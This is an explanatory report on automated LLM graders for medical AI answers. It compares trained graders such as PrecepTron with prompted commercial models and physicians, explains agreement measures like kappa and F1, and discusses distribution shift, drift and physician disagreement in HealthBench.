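# Can automated graders trained on physicians' scores be trusted to certify medical AI answers?

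## What is an automated grader, and what would it mean for it to certify a medical answer?

An automated grader is a language model that scores what another AI system has written. Many papers call it an "LLM judge". In medicine, the text to score is usually prose, such as a reply to a patient's question, a list of possible diagnoses, or a summary of a hospital record. A short program can mark a multiple-choice exam against an answer key, but there is no such key for a paragraph advising a patient about chest pain, because many wordings would be right and one missing warning could make the advice dangerous. Someone with medical training therefore has to read it.

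Physicians cannot read AI answers as fast as AI systems now write them. More than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information, according to OpenAI figures in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). OpenAI's weekly count rose from over 230 million people in January, according to The Decoder's *Dr. ChatGPT is now officially in, as OpenAI launches dedicated health section*, to over 300 million in July, according to *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. The Decoder also reported that more than 260 doctors gave OpenAI feedback on its models' outputs some 600,000 times over two years. Assuming one answer per user, that unusually large effort would cover 1.5% of a single day's answers.

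The time and cost of having physicians score AI answers explain a large part of the interest in automated graders. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) report that a physician needs about ten minutes to score one AI-written summary of a patient's record, while their best grader took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents. *AI Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, a set of University of Wisconsin teaching slides by Liao and Chen, puts the cost of the physician's scoring at $50 per summary, based on a consulting rate of $300 an hour. At these rates, scoring a thousand summaries would take about 167 hours of physicians' time and cost $50,000, compared with roughly $50 of computing for the grader.

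Certifying an answer or a whole system means declaring it acceptable based on the grader's verdict, without a clinician reading each answer, so the grader needs far more than speed.

### One answer, from question to verdict

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 only the opening words of a published hospital case about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue. GPT-5 suggested three diagnoses: an overactive thyroid with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), atrial fibrillation from ageing of the heart, and atrial flutter. The true diagnosis was a fistula (an abnormal passage) between the gullet and the sac around the heart, which developed after a catheter procedure to treat atrial fibrillation.

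The answer then went to a grader. According to *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), a grader usually receives the original question, the answer, and either a reference answer or a rubric. A rubric is a written list of criteria and points. Here the rubric was the Bond score, which allows marks of 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and reserves 5 for a list that contains the correct diagnosis. The grader had to return a number and a written justification in a fixed format that a program can read. A simple rule then counted a 5 as solved.

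The grader, a trained model named PrecepTron, gave this answer a 5, although none of the three diagnoses is the fistula. Buckley and colleagues call the case borderline and suggest that the grader may have reproduced the leniency of the physicians whose scores it was trained on. If so, it is hard to say whether the grader or the physicians made the mistake. A false pass is an answer that the grader accepts but physicians would reject, and these physicians might have accepted this one too.

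The written justification offers limited protection against a wrong score. Croxford and colleagues had two prompted graders score the same patient summary for how well it integrated its material. GPT-4o gave it 5 out of 5 for "excellent synthesis". GPT-o3-mini gave it 2, the physicians' median score, on the grounds that it strung together loosely grouped statements. Both explanations sound plausible, and a reader who had not seen the summary could not have chosen between them.

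Graders can return something other than a score. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, also describes graders that pick the better of two answers, check an answer's facts against a reference, or attach a safety label.

### Prompted graders, trained graders and ensembles

A prompted grader is a general-purpose model whose users write the rubric into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and change nothing inside the model. *Artificial Authority*, a review, distinguishes zero-shot prompts, which hold only instructions, from one-shot and few-shot prompts, which add one or several examples. Li and colleagues found prompting in nearly all of their 134 studies. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), the researchers prompted GPT-5.1 to pick the diagnoses out of AI answers and to decide whether an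 AI system had echoed a clinician. When a clinician checked the results, at least 95% of what each grader had marked was right, and each had found at least 96% of what it should have marked. But these tasks are close to clerical, and success at them is little evidence that a grader can recognise unsafe advice.

A trained grader starts as the same sort of model, but its makers fine-tune it by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. For each example, they give the model an answer and the rubric, compare its output with the physicians' score, and shift the weights slightly to make that score more probable. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources this takes. It freezes the original weights and learns only a correction to each large matrix of weights, written as the product of two thin matrices. A matrix of 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds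 25 million numbers; at rank 16, the setting that Buckley and colleagues used, the two thin matrices hold 160,000 between them. The researchers suspect that a short LoRA run also keeps the model from merely memorising a small set of examples, because such a run cannot change the weights much.

A grader trained on physicians' scores learns to imitate the particular physicians who supplied them. Training does not guarantee a better grader than prompting does. Croxford and colleagues measured graders' agreement with physicians by intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement between numerical scores. Training raised the small model Llama 3.1 8B from 0.332 to 0.560, while GPT-o3-mini reached 0.818 without this training, using five examples in its prompt.

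An ensemble combines several verdicts by voting or averaging. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* uses such a "jury" to check facts in clinical summaries. Pooling removes the members' independent errors but not the ones they share. Discussion among the members can also add errors. When Croxford and colleagues had several copies of GPT-o3-mini discuss a summary, two praised its chronological order and the group settled on 5 for organisation, while the physicians' median was 3. A single copy working alone had identified a misplaced event and given 3. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites Williams and colleagues' comparison of five graders with clinicians, in which a jury improved agreement only a little.

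### Comparing systems, approving a system, clearing an answer

How accurate a grader has to be depends on how its scores are used. Comparing two AI systems is the least demanding use, because much of the grader's error cancels out. Suppose its score for a single answer typically differs from the physicians' score by one point on a five-point scale, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Over 400 answers these errors largely cancel, and the typical error of the average is 1/√400, or 0.05 of a point. A constant bias also cancels, because if the grader scores every answer half a point too low, both systems lose half a point and keep their order.

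A grader's bias does not cancel out when it favours one of the systems being compared. Li and colleagues list known biases of this kind, including preferences for longer answers and for the output of related models. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) is a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. When a system comes from the same developer as the grader, *JHealthBench-L* also reports that system's rank under another grader, to guard against a preference for related models.

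Approving a system means comparing its score with a fixed threshold, so a grader's bias matters even if it is the same for every system. All nine candidate graders in *JHealthBench-L* scored more strictly than the physicians did. Uniform strictness would not change how systems rank, but it could fail a system that physicians would approve, and uniform leniency could approve one that they would fail.

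A system's average score can also pass the threshold when it handles one kind of case badly. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 mental health conversations among HealthBench's 5,000 and found that 4.5% of them (about 15) concerned a suicidal crisis and 0.9% (3) concerned psychosis. A system could mishandle all of these and its overall score would barely change. Approval therefore requires evidence that the grader's scores are accurate in absolute terms, and accurate within each kind of case where a bad answer could hurt someone.

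When a grader certifies a single answer, its errors can't cancel out as they can across many answers. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a grader on patients' questions about surgery, and the grader chose the same category as the physicians for 93.1% of answers. It rated the system as a whole neither better nor worse than the physicians did, which is good evidence for using it to estimate overall performance. But it put about 7 answers in 100 in a different category, and opposite errors on other people's answers don't help a patient who receives one of those.

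*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* found much worse results when it compared six graders with experts on German clinical texts. Replacing the experts with a grader changed the category of 57.2% of individually scored texts, reversed the winner in 41.7% of head-to-head pairs, and left 10.2% of clinical errors undetected. A reversed pair may not change a ranking based on thousands of pairs, but if a grader misses an error in an answer that no clinician will read, the error reaches the patient.

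To certify individual answers, a grader needs either a low rate of false passes on the kind of answer it is grading or a reliable way to withhold a verdict and refer the answer to a clinician. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* points out that it remains unclear whether graders can detect when they lack the basis for a verdict.

### How researchers measure agreement

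Percent agreement is the share of answers to which the grader and the physicians give the same score. Exact matches are rare on a fine scale, so researchers often allow a tolerance. Buckley and colleagues count a match when the two scores are within one point on the Bond scale, or within 10% of the maximum on other rubrics. Tolerances are reasonable, since physicians themselves differ by a point, but they can make a grader look better than it is. With a one-point tolerance, a grader that gave every answer a 4 would count as agreeing with the physicians whenever they gave 3, 4 or 5.

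Cohen's kappa corrects for this sort of empty success. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would arise if the grader handed out its scores at random, in the same proportions as before:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which makes little sense on a scale where 0 against 5 is a far more serious disagreement than 4 against 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa squares the distance between the two scores, so a one-point miss counts as 1 and a three-point miss as 9. It then divides the total by the total that random pairing would produce, and subtracts the result from 1. Agreement within a tolerance and weighted kappa can move in opposite directions. On one emergency-department task, Buckley and colleagues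 found that training raised the share of scores within one point from 87% to 91%, while weighted kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60.

F1 suits yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether an answer is unsafe. It combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe answers that the grader flags). Liao and Chen write it as F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The formula leaves out correctly passed answers, so a grader cannot raise its score by passing answers that are easy to recognize as safe.

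Li and colleagues found correlation in use for continuous scores. It measures only whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a grader that always marks one point too high correlates perfectly with the physicians. Correlation may therefore be adequate for comparing systems, but it can't justify approving one.

### A thousand answers, fifty of them unsafe

A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. Physicians read 1,000 answers and find 50 unsafe. A grader flags 40 of those 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 safe answers.

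| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: unsafe | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Physicians: safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The grader and the physicians both pass 855 answers and both flag 40, so they agree on 89.5% of the answers. Chance alone would produce most of that agreement. The physicians pass 95% of the answers and the grader passes 86.5%, so if they gave verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both pass 82.175% of the answers and both flag 0.675%, for a total of 82.85%. Kappa is therefore (0.895 − 0.8285) / (1 − 0.8285), or about 0.39.

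A grader that passes every answer would agree with the physicians on all 950 safe answers, for 95% agreement. This is higher than the agreement of the previous grader, which caught four-fifths of the dangerous answers, so anyone choosing between the two on percent agreement would pick the one that catches none. The grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0, because its chance agreement is also 95%.

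An F1 score means little unless the reader knows which verdict it treats as the target. With "unsafe" as the target, the working grader scores 80/185, or 0.43, and the grader that passes everything scores 0. With "safe" as the target, they score 0.94 and 0.97, so the useless grader again ranks higher.

A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common unsafe answers are. If 500 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, and the working grader still catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, agreement drops to 85% but kappa rises to 0.70, even though the grader hasn't changed. Kappas from sets with different shares of unsafe answers are therefore not comparable. Kappa also doesn't give the count that matters most for certification, which in the earlier set is the 10 unsafe answers among the 865 that the grader passes.

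### Shift and drift

Each of these figures describes a grader on one set of answers, at one time, against one panel, and any of the three can change after validation.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases or answers researchers used to validate a grader and those it now receives. Suppose researchers validated a grader on answers to adults' questions about medicines, and it then receives answers to parents' questions about a feverish infant. The correct dose now depends on the child's weight, and nobody knows how reliably the grader detects an answer that ignores weight. Liao and Chen list changes in population, workflow and documentation style as common causes of shift. Moving to another country or language is also a shift, so *JHealthBench-L* checked its graders again, against physicians' verdicts on 77 cases.

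Grader drift is a change over time in how a grader scores, or in how well its scores match clinicians'. For example, a hospital might rely on a commercial model that its supplier updates in the summer. The same answer, telling a patient with chest pain to see a doctor "this week", could then score 2 out of 5 in March and 4 in September. Exact version numbers help trace such changes. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* gives the dated version of its grader, and *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* calls for versioned analyses as grader systems change. A hospital that stores a trained grader on its own machines can keep the scores for old answers from changing, but the grader's match with clinicians may still worsen as new kinds of answer arrive.

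Standard drift is a change in what clinicians count as a good answer. Suppose a panel gave full marks to answers recommending daily aspirin to healthy 65-year-olds, and a new guideline then advises against starting it at that age. The grader still gives those answers full marks, although they are now wrong. Its agreement with the panel's old scores stays as high as it was at validation, because the patients, their questions and the grader's weights haven't changed.

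## How closely do graders trained on physicians' scores match physicians?

The most detailed evidence comes from PrecepTron, the grader that gave top marks to the answer that missed the fistula. Buckley and colleagues trained it on physicians' scores and tested it on five clinical tasks, using cases left out of its training. On three tasks, its scores were within a set tolerance of the physicians' scores at least as often as two physicians' scores were within that tolerance of each other. It matched the physicians on only one task when agreement was measured by kappa.

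### The physicians and the tasks

PrecepTron was trained on GRAND-ROUNDS, a dataset that Buckley and colleagues assembled from seven published studies and some unpublished scores of their own. It contains 9,217 physician scores for 5,250 answers. Nine AI models and 160 clinicians wrote the answers, but only 11 physicians scored them, so a grader trained on the dataset reflects the preferences of those 11 people.

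Two of the tasks require a list of possible diagnoses, which physicians scored on the Bond scale. One uses difficult hospital cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), and the other uses the cases of real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The "landmark" diagnostic cases have a 19-point rubric, with points for evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis, the correct final diagnosis and sensible next steps. Grey Matters tests patient management, with a separate rubric for each question. For NEJM Healer, physicians scored consultation notes on a 10-point scale that covers the case summary, the list of diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The researchers dropped a sixth task, on plans for diagnostic tests, because its scores were heavily skewed towards the top.

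Anyone can download 7,395 of the scores, but the release leaves out the emergency scores because the records contain private patient information. Outside researchers therefore can't check PrecepTron's result on the one task that uses a hospital's own emergency patients.

### Training on 2 to 46 cases

Buckley and colleagues started from Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion weights. It runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so a hospital can grade answers about its own patients without sending their records to an outside company. The researchers trained a separate correction to the model, called a LoRA adapter, for each rubric, and the two Bond tasks share one. PrecepTron is therefore four graders built on one model, and a task with a new rubric needs a new adapter and new physician scores.

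The researchers split the data by case, so all the answers to a given case went into either training or the test. Many people and AI models answered the same case. If some of those answers had gone into training and others into the test, PrecepTron could have learned that the diagnosis in a particular case is Chagas disease, and then scored the test answers by looking for those words. For each task, the researchers used one-fifth of the cases for training, or two cases if the task had fewer than ten. This gave between 2 and 46 training cases per task.

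Training on 93 scored answers from two landmark cases raised agreement with physicians on the remaining landmark cases from 46% to 61%, a large gain from a small amount of physicians' work. But the test is narrow, because its 185 landmark answers cover only four cases and its management answers cover only three. The study's confidence intervals come from resampling answers rather than cases, so they don't account for the possibility that the grader might do worse on a new case.

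Scores in such datasets often cluster near the top because the AI systems perform well. A model can then reduce its training error by predicting a high score nearly every time. To counter this, Buckley and colleagues grouped the training answers by whether their scores fell in the low, middle or high third of each scale. They then repeated answers in the smaller groups until each group matched the largest or reached five times its original size. With 200 high scores, 50 middle ones and 10 low ones, for example, the middle group would grow to 200 and the low group to 50.

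Without this oversampling, kappa on the consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, as PrecepTron's scores became concentrated around the most common ones. Agreement within the tolerance barely reflected the problem, falling only from 79% to 77%. On the other four tasks, kappa changed by at most 0.02, and on three of them the agreement percentage was two to four points higher without oversampling. The evidence that oversampling helps therefore comes from one task, although kappa fell sharply there without it.

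Buckley and colleagues also tested whether PrecepTron gave higher scores to answers because they sounded like AI. AI systems write in a recognisable style and often earn high scores, so a grader might learn to associate the two. The researchers retrained the landmark adapter on human answers only and compared its scores with those of the standard adapter. They found no evidence that PrecepTron had been scoring answers on style in this way.

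### PrecepTron, commercial models and physicians on five tasks

Buckley and colleagues compared PrecepTron with prompted graders, including three large commercial models that received the published rubric but no scored examples. In the table, each percentage is the share of scores within the tolerance, with the quadratic-weighted kappa in brackets.

| Task | Physicians with each other | PrecepTron | Qwen3-32B before training | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
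|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases | 92% (0.68) | 92% (0.71) | 82% (0.55) | 87% (0.65) | 74% (0.56) | 83% (0.62) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% (0.92) | 61% (0.80) | 46% (0.62) | 30% (0.54) | 28% (0.48) | 68% (0.80) |
| Grey Matters management | 95% (0.90) | 80% (0.78) | 72% (0.75) | 71% (0.86) | 84% (0.88) | 80% (0.88) |
| NEJM Healer notes | 77% (0.83) | 81% (0.80) | 76% (0.54) | 75% (0.58) | 82% (0.81) | 78% (0.71) |
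| Emergency cases | 88% (0.66) | 91% (0.60) | 87% (0.68) | 87% (0.72) | 91% (0.77) | 86% (0.73) |

Training raised agreement on every task, by 4 to 15 percentage points. The largest remaining gap is on management, where PrecepTron's scores fell within the tolerance for 80% of answers, compared with 95% for pairs of physicians. This gap is serious for certification because advice on what to do next can harm a patient more directly than a list of possible diagnoses.

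PrecepTron is not consistently better than the commercial models. On four of the five tasks, at least one commercial model matches or exceeds PrecepTron's percentage agreement with physicians, and on management and emergency cases all three have a higher kappa. But it is hard to know which commercial model to use. Gemini agreed with the physicians on 68% of the landmark answers and Claude on 28%, yet Claude graded better than Gemini on management, notes and emergency cases. A hospital would need physicians' scores to find out which model suits its task, and could use some of those scores to train a grader instead.

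The commercial models also varied in strictness from task to task. On the NEJM cases, physicians gave answers 88% of the available marks on average, while Claude, the harshest of the three models, gave 71%. On emergency cases Claude was the most lenient, giving 82% against the physicians' 78%. GPT-5 scored the landmark answers 15 percentage points below the physicians. Adding a fixed number of points to a model's scores would not correct for this, because the right correction depends on the task. Averaging the three models' scores did not solve the problem either. The average agreed with physicians on 44% of landmark answers, compared with 61% for PrecepTron and 68% for Gemini.

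Some of PrecepTron's figures depend on which training run the researchers chose to report. The kappa of 0.80 on consultation notes comes from a single run, while the average over three runs that differed only in their random starting point was 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.06. On emergency cases, the three-run average was 0.63, slightly above the 0.60 in the table.

The comparison with physicians also favours PrecepTron. The physicians' figures come from comparing one physician with another on answers that at least two had scored. The researchers compared PrecepTron with the score the physicians had agreed on or, where there was none, with the average of their scores. An average contains less random error than a single score. If every score, whether from a physician or a grader, has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, two physicians will typically differ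 by √2, or 1.41 points. The grader will typically differ from the average of two physicians by only √1.5, or 1.22 points. A grader could therefore appear to beat physicians by a small margin without being more consistent.

### Why the choice of measure matters

Under the one-point tolerance on the Bond scale, a grader that gives 5 where the physicians gave 4 counts as matching them, even though it has wrongly judged that the correct diagnosis is in the list. In their experiment with shortened cases, Buckley and colleagues counted only a 5 as a solved case. The 92% agreement on NEJM cases therefore doesn't measure how often PrecepTron is right about whether a case was solved.

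The tolerance is also uneven. The Bond scale has no 1, so only a 0 matches a physician's 0, while a 2, 3 or 4 matches a physician's 3.

On the emergency cases, training raised agreement within the tolerance but lowered kappa. This can happen if a grader makes fewer large errors but the remaining ones are bigger. Suppose that before training, 13 of the grader's scores on 100 answers differ from the physicians' by two points each, which adds 13 × 4 = 52 to the sum of squared errors. After training, only 9 fall outside the tolerance, but they differ by three points each and add 9 × 9 = 81. Agreement rises by four percentage points, while the squared error from large misses rises by more than half. Kappa can also fall if training makes the grader's scores less varied, because chance agreement then becomes more likely.

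The first explanation would be more worrying for certification. A grader that gives a 5 to an answer that deserves a 2 has approved a bad answer, and a higher share of near matches on other answers doesn't make up for that.

### Would a better prompt do as well?

Buckley and colleagues tried two ways of using the same physicians' scores without changing any weights. The first, few-shot prompting, put five scored examples in Qwen3-32B's prompt. This helped on some tasks but lowered agreement from 76% to 67% on the consultation notes. The second used GEPA, a program that tests up to 15 candidate prompts and keeps the one whose scores come closest to the physicians' on cases set aside for this. GEPA was just as inconsistent, and it lowered agreement on management from 72% to 63%.

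The paper concludes that prompting can't match training, but the prompting methods were tested only on Qwen3-32B. The commercial models received no scored examples. Five examples might have been enough, for instance, to correct GPT-5's overly harsh grading of the landmark cases.

Few-shot prompting has also had inconsistent effects on models other than Qwen3-32B. In Croxford and colleagues' study of clinical summaries (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), five examples raised GPT-o3-mini's intraclass correlation with physicians only from 0.803 to 0.818, and lowered GPT-4o's from 0.730 to 0.698. A single example reduced the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 0.332 to almost zero. Examples were hardly necessary for GPT-o3-mini, because its scores were already close to the physicians' with the rubric alone.

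### Re-scoring five published studies

Buckley and colleagues next had PrecepTron re-score the answers from five published studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on. They compared its scores with the original physicians' scores, and each study's main findings held up. GPT-4 again did well on the NEJM cases, as Kanjee and colleagues had found in 2023. In the 2024 study of consultation notes by Cabral and colleagues, the chatbot and the attending physicians ranked in the same order as before. In two trials by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 still did as well as or better than physicians who used conventional resources, on both diagnosis and management. In the emergency study by Brodeur and colleagues (2026), accuracy still rose between triage and admission, and OpenAI's o1 model was about as accurate as internal medicine physicians.

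This is good evidence that PrecepTron can compare groups of answers. A research team could use it to test a new model on the same cases and see how it ranks against the physicians and chatbots in the earlier studies, without reconvening the panel.

PrecepTron's agreement with the original studies is much weaker evidence that their findings are correct. It was trained on GRAND-ROUNDS, which draws on these same studies, so it agrees with them partly because it learned from their scores. If a panel scored fluent AI answers too generously, PrecepTron would probably repeat the error and appear to confirm the result. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that re-scoring reproduces a study's standard of evaluation and does not reassess the clinical questions. The re-scoring also did not repeat the original trials' randomised comparisons or the way physicians worked with an AI system while answering.

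The re-scoring is also a weak test of the grader, because comparing group averages is the least demanding use of its scores. Repeating the exercise with untrained Qwen3-32B would have made the test stronger. If the untrained model had also reproduced all five findings, the exercise would provide little evidence about the benefit of training on physicians' scores.

### Clinical summaries, where a prompted grader came out ahead

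Croxford and colleagues were less favourable about training. Seven physicians had scored 200 AI-written summaries of patients' records using PDSQI-9, a rubric whose nine items include accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and the absence of stigmatising language. The researchers used 160 of the summaries for training and development and 40 for testing. They compared the physicians' median score with each grader's median score over seven runs.

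Two open models were trained in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, the method behind PrecepTron, on individual physicians' scores. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model two responses to the same prompt and adjusts its weights to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. To make the grader less lenient, the better response was the physicians' median scores, and the worse one was those same scores, each raised by a point.

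Nearly all of the benefit came from the second stage. Supervised fine-tuning contributed only 0.024 of Llama 3.1 8B's rise in intraclass correlation from 0.332 to 0.560. The larger Mixtral 8×22B rose from 0.733 to 0.746. One supervised run of Mixtral took 24 hours on two high-end processors, and one DPO run took 60. According to *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, a trade-press account of the study, the small trained models also tended towards extreme scores and sometimes returned them in the wrong format.

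Even Mixtral's 0.746 overstates its agreement with physicians, because the researchers used a form of intraclass correlation that ignores a constant difference in strictness. Mixtral typically scored one point above the physicians both before and after training. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, does penalise such a difference. Trained Mixtral's alpha was only 0.459, while GPT-4o's was 0.574 with no examples and no training, although the two models had nearly the same intraclass correlation. DPO was supposed to make Mixtral stricter, but on this evidence it didn't do so to a useful extent.

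The best grader, GPT-o3-mini with five examples, had an alpha of 0.677. It was somewhat lenient, usually giving either the physicians' score or one point more. This is dangerous for certification because a lenient grader could certify answers that physicians would reject.

Croxford and colleagues also put GPT-o3-mini in the place of each physician in turn and found no significant change in the group's agreement. This is weak evidence that the grader is interchangeable with a physician. Six of the seven raters stay the same, so even a mediocre replacement may barely affect the group's agreement, and a comparison on a small test set can miss a real difference.

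The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Buckley and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model and found that it did about as well as the best commercial model on most tasks. Croxford and colleagues trained one much smaller model, which stayed well behind, and one large model, which was already fairly good and hardly improved. Both results fit the view that training helps most when the starting model handles the rubric badly, and adds little when the criteria are clear and the model is capable.

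A well-defined task is also easier to grade. *AI Consilium* describes clinical summarisation as a relatively constrained task and warns against generalising from the high agreement there. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, the grader for surgical patients' questions chose from only four categories and reached a kappa of 0.852. That is higher than PrecepTron's kappa on any of its five tasks, though the answers differ too much for a direct comparison.

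### Training on another model's verdicts

Physicians' scores are expensive to collect in large numbers, but some groups have them, usually because a hospital was already checking its documents. In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, Hudson, James and colleagues (2026) trained models on clinicians' grades of 1,876 discharge summaries. Other groups train on verdicts from a stronger language model and use physicians to check or test the result.

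In *AutoMedEval*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) trained a grader for answers to general medical questions. They took about 10,000 questions from a public medical dataset, had two medical chatbots answer them, and used GPT-4 to compare the answers with a reference. GPT-4 could look up medical textbooks and guidance on evaluation when it was uncertain. Two chief physicians checked its verdicts and discarded 305, leaving 9,569. The researchers then trained a model with 13 billion parameters on a selection of these verdicts and similar ones from ChatGPT. They started with the lower-quality verdicts so that the model learned the form of an evaluation before its finer points.

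Two rounds of correction followed. GPT-4 suggested revisions for the training cases that the grader had judged wrongly, and a second copy of GPT-4 assessed the suggestions. If the two copies still disagreed after three exchanges, a chief physician decided.

Five doctors then scored chatbot answers to 1,130 test questions. AutoMedEval's scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the doctors', compared with 0.51 for GPT-4 and 0.57 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It agreed with the doctors about how two answers compared in 74.6% of cases, and about the order of three answers in 48.7%. AutoMedEval beat GPT-4 even though it was trained largely on GPT-4's verdicts. In a control experiment, the same base model trained in the ordinary way on 9,000 GPT-4 verdicts reached a correlation of 0.52, almost the same as GPT-4's. The staged training and the corrections account for the rest of AutoMedEval's improvement.

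These results fall far short of what certification requires. If a grader puts three answers in the wrong order about half the time, we can have little confidence in its rating of any one of them. The doctors' reference score is also a poor guide to safety, because it averages relevance, fluency and medical correctness. An answer with 5 for relevance, 5 for fluency and 1 for correctness would average 3.7 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues state that their grader is not intended to prove that a medical model is fit for real-world use.

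A grader can agree well with physicians on average but poorly on medical correctness, the criterion that matters most for certification. *AI Consilium* recommends validating a grader against physicians separately on each criterion, which would expose this problem. It cites a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which even the best grader reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* likewise found that graders' agreement with experts varied by criterion.

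### Training on deliberate errors

MedVAL uses no physicians' scores in training. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write a normal version of each medical text, such as a summary of a radiology report, and a version containing errors. The researchers picked the severity of the errors at random from four levels, which they had defined with physicians and placed on a scale from 0 to 1: no risk (0), low risk (0.33), moderate risk (0.67) and high risk (1).

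GPT-4o doesn't always produce errors of the severity that the prompt requests. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o grade both versions as well, and kept a pair only if the grades were close to the intended severity. If c is the grade of the normal version, e the grade of the version with errors, and d the intended severity, the consistency score is:

consistency = 1 − [c² + (e − d)² + (e − c − d)²] / 6

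The first two terms measure how far each grade is from its target, and the third measures how far the gap between the grades is from the intended gap. Dividing by 6, the largest possible total, keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose the prompt specified high-risk errors (d = 1) and GPT-4o graded the normal version 0. A grade of 0.67 for the other version gives a consistency of 0.96, which passes the 0.9 threshold. A grade of 0.33 gives 0.85, so the researchers discard the pair. This filter kept 1,131 of 2,000 examples.

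The filter removes muddled examples, but it can't remove a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o wrongly treats a certain omission as harmless, it may plant that omission as a low-risk error and then grade it as one. The example would then pass the filter, and the new grader would learn the mistake.

For the test, twelve physicians graded 840 AI outputs across six tasks, three of which had played no part in training. The physicians did not know that the researchers had asked for errors in many of the outputs. Training raised the average F1 of five models from 37% to 51% on the four risk levels, and from 66% to 83% when the researchers merged the levels into safe (no or low risk) and unsafe (moderate or high risk).

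Most of that second improvement comes from one very weak model, Llama 3.2 3B. It flagged only 9% of unsafe outputs before training, and its F1 rose from 15% to 81%. The average for the other four models rose only from 79% to 83%. In the study by Croxford and colleagues, the weakest model also gained most, while the stronger one hardly changed.

After training on physicians' scores, GPT-4o flagged 79.2% of the outputs that physicians considered unsafe, down from 83.5%. It also wrongly flagged fewer safe outputs, 9.4% instead of 13.9%. Its F1 on the four risk levels rose from 54.5% to 58.7%, so a developer who watched only F1 would have adopted a grader that missed more unsafe outputs. GPT-4o Mini got better at both catching unsafe outputs and passing safe ones, so training does not always involve this trade-off.

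Aali and colleagues also report that a GPT-4o grader was statistically no worse than a single physician, within a margin of five percentage points of F1. The comparison is based on the 90 outputs that more than one physician had graded, 15 for each task. It calculates F1 across four risk levels but ignores their order, so calling a high-risk output harmless counts as one error, the same as confusing no risk with low risk.

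## What is a grader's agreement worth when physicians disagree with one another?

Developers often defend a grader by arguing that it agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. OpenAI made this case in May 2025 for GPT-4.1, the grader in HealthBench, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Buckley and colleagues held PrecepTron to the same standard. This standard gets easier to meet the more the physicians disagree, and meeting it doesn't show whether the physicians were right.

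### How OpenAI tested its grader

HealthBench scores AI answers against 48,562 criteria. Physicians wrote most of these for a single conversation each, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many conversations, and OpenAI tested its grader only on those 34. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" on 29,511 cases in this test data. A case is one AI answer paired with one criterion. In 94% of the cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict.

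OpenAI measured agreement by macro F1, which is the plain average of the F1 score for "met" and the F1 score for "not met". The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, but a grader that always chose "met" would score only about 0.44.

GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' individual verdicts. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. *HealthBench*, a summary on the teaching site DAIR.AI Academy, puts GPT-4.1 between the 51st and 88th percentile of physicians, depending on the theme. This ranking favors typical verdicts, which aren't always good ones, so a physician who alone notices a dangerous drug interaction ranks lower for it.

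The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, and no grader can match both sides of a split. A rough calculation still puts the highest possible macro F1 well above GPT-4.1's 0.709, although Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that this score reflects disagreement among the physicians more than any weakness in the model. If every case had two physicians, the shares of "met" verdicts and of splits would imply that both chose "met" in about 66% of cases and "not met" in about 12%. One physician scored against the other would have a macro F1 of 0.68. A grader that got all the unanimous cases right would have at least 0.80, however it graded the splits, and could reach 0.86.

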